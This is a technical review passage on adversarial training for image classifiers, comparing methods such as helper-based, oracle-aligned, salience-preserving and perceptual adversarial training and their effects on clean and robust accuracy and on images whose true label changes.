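*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) finds that ordinary adversarial training makes the margin too large in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Its remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training images that lie beyond the usual bound and carry a different label.

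HAT extends TRADES, a form of adversarial training that has one loss term for clean accuracy and another that penalises differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes HAT's addition as a third term, meant to stop the margin from growing too far. The steps, as given in *HALO* (2025), are:

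1. Train an ordinary network on clean images.
2. Attack the robust network that is being trained, which gives a perturbation δ of the image x.
3. Double the perturbation to make a helper image, x + 2δ.
4. Label the helper image with the ordinary network's prediction for x + δ.

Suppose x is a cat and the ordinary network classifies x + δ as a dog. The robust network must then classify x + δ as a cat and x + 2δ as a dog, so its boundary has to lie between them. At a bound of 8/255, the helper image x + 2δ can be 16/255 from the original, a distance at which many CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous.

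Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helper images "wrongly labelled", but the new label may be right if the perturbation has changed what people see. The ordinary network's predictions aren't a reliable sign of such a change, because patterns that people ignore can easily alter them. The network may also still classify x + δ as "cat", in which case the helper image gets that label too, and the robust network learns to keep predicting "cat" at twice the usual distance.

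*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a HAT-trained ResNet-18 with 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In another study, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES had 80.53% clean accuracy and 49.42% under AutoAttack, although differences in training make the comparison rough. These figures suggest that HAT improves clean accuracy, but they don't measure whether it makes the model better at changing its prediction when a perturbation changes an image's meaning.

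Later work has kept the same measures of success. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also tries to prevent unnecessary growth of the margin, and *Robust Alignment* (2026), which cites HAT, again seeks a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) suggests that a larger training radius can lower clean accuracy more than it improves robustness. At the end of training, the ReBAT method reached 82.05% clean accuracy and 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising its training bound to 10/255 partway through lowered clean accuracy to 78.82% and raised AutoAttack accuracy to only 51.09%. The paper's own method, RPAT++, reached 82.76% and 50.71% without the larger bound.

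### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues address label changes most directly in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022). They wanted CIFAR-10 models to resist attacks at 16/255, where some perturbed images keep their label and others don't. In their example, an attack at this bound makes a frog look partly like a deer, but standard training still uses the label "frog". Raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 cut the clean accuracy of a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 81.12% to 64.93%.

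Their ideal was a model that keeps its answer when the true label stays the same, switches to the new label when it changes, and can give any answer when the image has no label. They considered human labels too expensive to collect during training, so they used two attacks meant to produce the right kind of image without anyone checking.

To create label-changing images, these methods use a large perturbation bound to attack the model being trained. Perturbations made with a robust model tend to resemble another class, so these methods use the model's prediction as a stand-in for human judgment.

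For label-preserving images, they change what the attack tries to maximise:

classification loss − λ · LPIPS(original, perturbed)

The second term penalises LPIPS, an image distance computed from a network's activations. When λ is 0, this is an ordinary attack. As λ grows, the attack has to fool the model while leaving those activations nearly the same. Addepalli and colleagues chose the smallest λ that seemed to keep the original label on most images.

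For a maximum bound of 16/255, training proceeds as follows:

1. Attack at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raise the bound steadily until it reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Up to 12/255, train the model to give perturbed images the same prediction as clean ones, as in TRADES.
3. Above 12/255, alternate between the two kinds of image. For label-preserving images, continue as before.
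4. For label-changing images, first attack at a bound of at least 16/255, then shrink the perturbation to the current bound. Train the model's prediction for the shrunken version towards a mixture of its predictions for the clean image and the full attack.

The weight of the clean prediction in this mixture starts at 100% and falls to 80% by the end of training. Suppose the model gives the clean image a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", and the attacked image 30% and 60%. The final target is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% "frog" and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% "deer".

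The target still favours "frog", as it nearly always does. If the model gives "frog" more than 62.5% on the clean image, "frog" stays on top in the target whatever the model predicts for the attacked image. The method therefore makes the model less certain about changed images but hardly ever teaches it to change its answer. If the attack has turned the frog into a convincing deer, the model still learns an invariance error, only with less confidence.

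A WideResNet trained this way had 85.32% clean accuracy and 58.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for AWP, a strong baseline. Accuracy at 16/255 rose from 30.87% to 35.31% under Square and Ray-S, two gradient-free attacks that Addepalli and colleagues consider label-preserving.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18. The "special targets" are the LPIPS penalty and the mixed predictions, and the first two accuracies under attack are for GAMA, a gradient-based attack.

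| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255, no special targets | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising radius, no special targets | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Rising radius and special targets | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Raising the radius gradually accounts for more of the gain in clean accuracy than the special targets do. The special targets also slightly lower accuracy under Square at 16/255, so the method's advantage over AWP there must come from other parts of the training. The larger drop under GAMA could be a good sign, if the model has begun to follow real changes of meaning, or it could be an ordinary loss of robustness. Human labels for the attacked images would help to settle this, but the three practical goals that Addepalli and colleagues evaluated do not include following a new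 label.

They offer some indirect evidence. In their examples, low-contrast pictures change meaning at smaller bounds than high-contrast ones, and their method's advantage over AWP grows with contrast. They take this to mean that the method adds robustness mainly where labels stay the same. They also prove that some value of λ makes the attack preserve labels, but the proof relies on making λ large enough to prevent any visible change, so it doesn't establish that the value they used is large enough.

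### Protecting the object in the picture

Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) keeps the ordinary bound and the original label but restricts where the perturbation can go. A salience map marks the parts of each training image that matter for its class. The method runs PGD on the whole image, removes the perturbation from pixel values marked as important, and trains on the result.

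People can supply the map, for example by outlining a bird. If they don't, an adversarially trained network selects the fewest pixel values that together account for more than half of the total size of its gradient. In tests, the attacker can change the whole image.

If the map covers the whole object, an attack can't redraw a frog as a deer, so the copied label is much more likely to be right. This avoids one cause of excessive invariance without identifying which images have changed class. But the model also never learns what to do when the object changes, and Redgrave and Czajka did not test any such images.

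The results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on the network. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It also includes PART, which does roughly the opposite by weakening the attack outside the important regions.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet-34, clean | WideResNet-34, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 74.39% | 28.40% | 83.85% | 45.52% |
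| PART | 79.99% | 34.89% | 78.48% | 33.84% |
| Salience-preserving | 82.34% | 35.10% | 86.07% | 36.50% |

Redgrave and Czajka describe robust accuracy at the larger bounds as comparable or better, but it fell by nine points on the WideResNet. The standard ResNet-18 is also a weak baseline, since Addepalli and colleagues report more than 48% for the same kind of model and training. Both PART and the salience method helped the ResNet-18, although they protect opposite parts of the image, so much of the gain may come from using a weaker attack during training, regardless of which part is protected.

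The effect of the maps is clearer on the bird photographs. A ResNet-50 reached 52.28% clean accuracy and 5.04% accuracy at 8/255 with outlines drawn by people, compared with 57.21% and 1.64% with maps from a network. The network's maps sometimes included a hummingbird feeder or other background that tends to appear with a certain bird. Protecting such cues lets the model keep using them, which may help on clean photographs but doesn't make it classify birds as people do.

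### Replacing the norm ball with a learned distance

Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw and colleagues, replaces the norm ball with the set of images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. If φ(x) is the list of a network's activations for image x, scaled so that large layers don't dominate, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The attack used in training starts from the clean image and searches for the perturbed image x′ that maximises

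loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows with distance outside it. To save time, the training attack doesn't pull the result back inside, so some training images lie slightly beyond the bound. The model then trains on x′ with the original label. The activations can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the model being trained.

This gave broad protection against attacks the model had not trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models against four attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, slight warping and colour changes. A model trained with AlexNet's distance withstood all four on 27.8% of images, compared with 1.0% for ordinary ℓ∞ training. But its clean accuracy was lower than the ℓ∞-trained model's (71.6% compared with 86.8%), as was its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone (28.7% compared with 49.0%).

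LPIPS measures how similar two images look rather than whether they share a label. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS computed with a normally trained AlexNet did not separate their label-preserving perturbations from their label-changing ones, but LPIPS computed with an adversarially trained network did. They sorted the perturbations by the type of model that produced them rather than by human labels, so this result is only a reason for caution about the AlexNet version.

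Using the model's own activations carries another risk. If the model ignores a feature, changing that feature barely changes the activations, so the attack can alter it almost freely. Training on the altered image with its old label could then strengthen the model's tendency to ignore the feature. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this.

### Training on images whose meaning has changed

The most direct remedy is to train the model on images whose perturbations change the correct label, using the new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues do this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They made 500 altered digits with the automated attack of Tramèr and colleagues, had ten people label them, and tested on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

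They first trained a network, either normally or adversarially, and then retrained it on the 500 altered digits. In a separate experiment, they retrained the normally trained network on both kinds of example, using 1,000 fresh PGD images and the same 500 digits in each round.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 0.3 | Agreement on hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
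| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining an adversarially trained network on altered digits alone undid much of its robustness to PGD. Training on both altered digits and PGD images kept most of that robustness and made the network's labels match people's more often, which is a reason to combine them. Combined training was still a compromise, since adversarial training alone did better on PGD images and ordinary training alone did better on altered digits. Combined training would give the highest overall accuracy if 43% to 90% of an attacker's images were altered digits and the rest were PGD images.

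The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues instead gave each altered digit the original image's label, the adversarially trained network's agreement with people fell from 57.9% to 28.0%, and its accuracy under PGD fell to 17.4%. The normally trained network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9%. This is an extreme case of copying old labels, because the retraining used only these altered images.

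A network can earn part of its agreement score without recognizing any changes in meaning. If the 100 hand-altered digits are the two sets of 50 that Tramèr and colleagues describe, people gave new labels to only about 57 of them, so a network that never changed its answer would score about 43%. Assuming that the networks correctly classified all the digits whose labels stayed the same, the adversarially trained one matched about 15 of the 57 new labels, and combined training raised this to 28. That is a substantial improvement, but the network still missed about half of the new labels.

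Part of the lost robustness may also be unavoidable, because some digits can change their label within this bound. PGD doesn't search specifically for those changes, so the fall from 88.9% to 79.0% probably also includes some real loss.

The study used one small network, 500 training examples and 100 PGD test images. Results also fluctuated during training. At one point the combined network reached 87% on PGD images and 76% on the altered digits, but those figures are optimistic because that point was chosen after seeing the test results. The method is promising enough to repeat on photographs, where the main obstacle would be making and labelling the altered images.

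### Checking a radius before training

With any of these methods, a developer still needs to check whether the chosen radius is safe. They can take a random sample of images, including ones that the current model classifies correctly under attack, and use a robust network to perturb each image towards other classes. Someone also edits a few by hand within the same bound. Several people then label the clean and altered versions, with "none of these" as an option so that a ruined picture doesn't count as a new class.

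If 10 of 200 images change class, the estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. A perfect classifier's robust accuracy at that radius would be at most about 95%. If none of the 200 change, the true share for that method of altering images could still be as high as 1.5%, and a better method might change more. If the share is too high for the application, the simplest fix is to use a smaller radius. If each image has its own radius, the largest radii need the most careful checking.

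Rauter and colleagues recommend that papers on defences also report robustness to invariance examples. The useful figure is the share of images whose true label changed that the model gives the new label, reported alongside clean and robust accuracy. Images whose true label stayed the same should be excluded, since a model can get those right by never changing its answer. Developers can also reuse the labelled images to test other models. For example, in 2023 Rauter and colleagues tested models on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had edited by hand in 2020.
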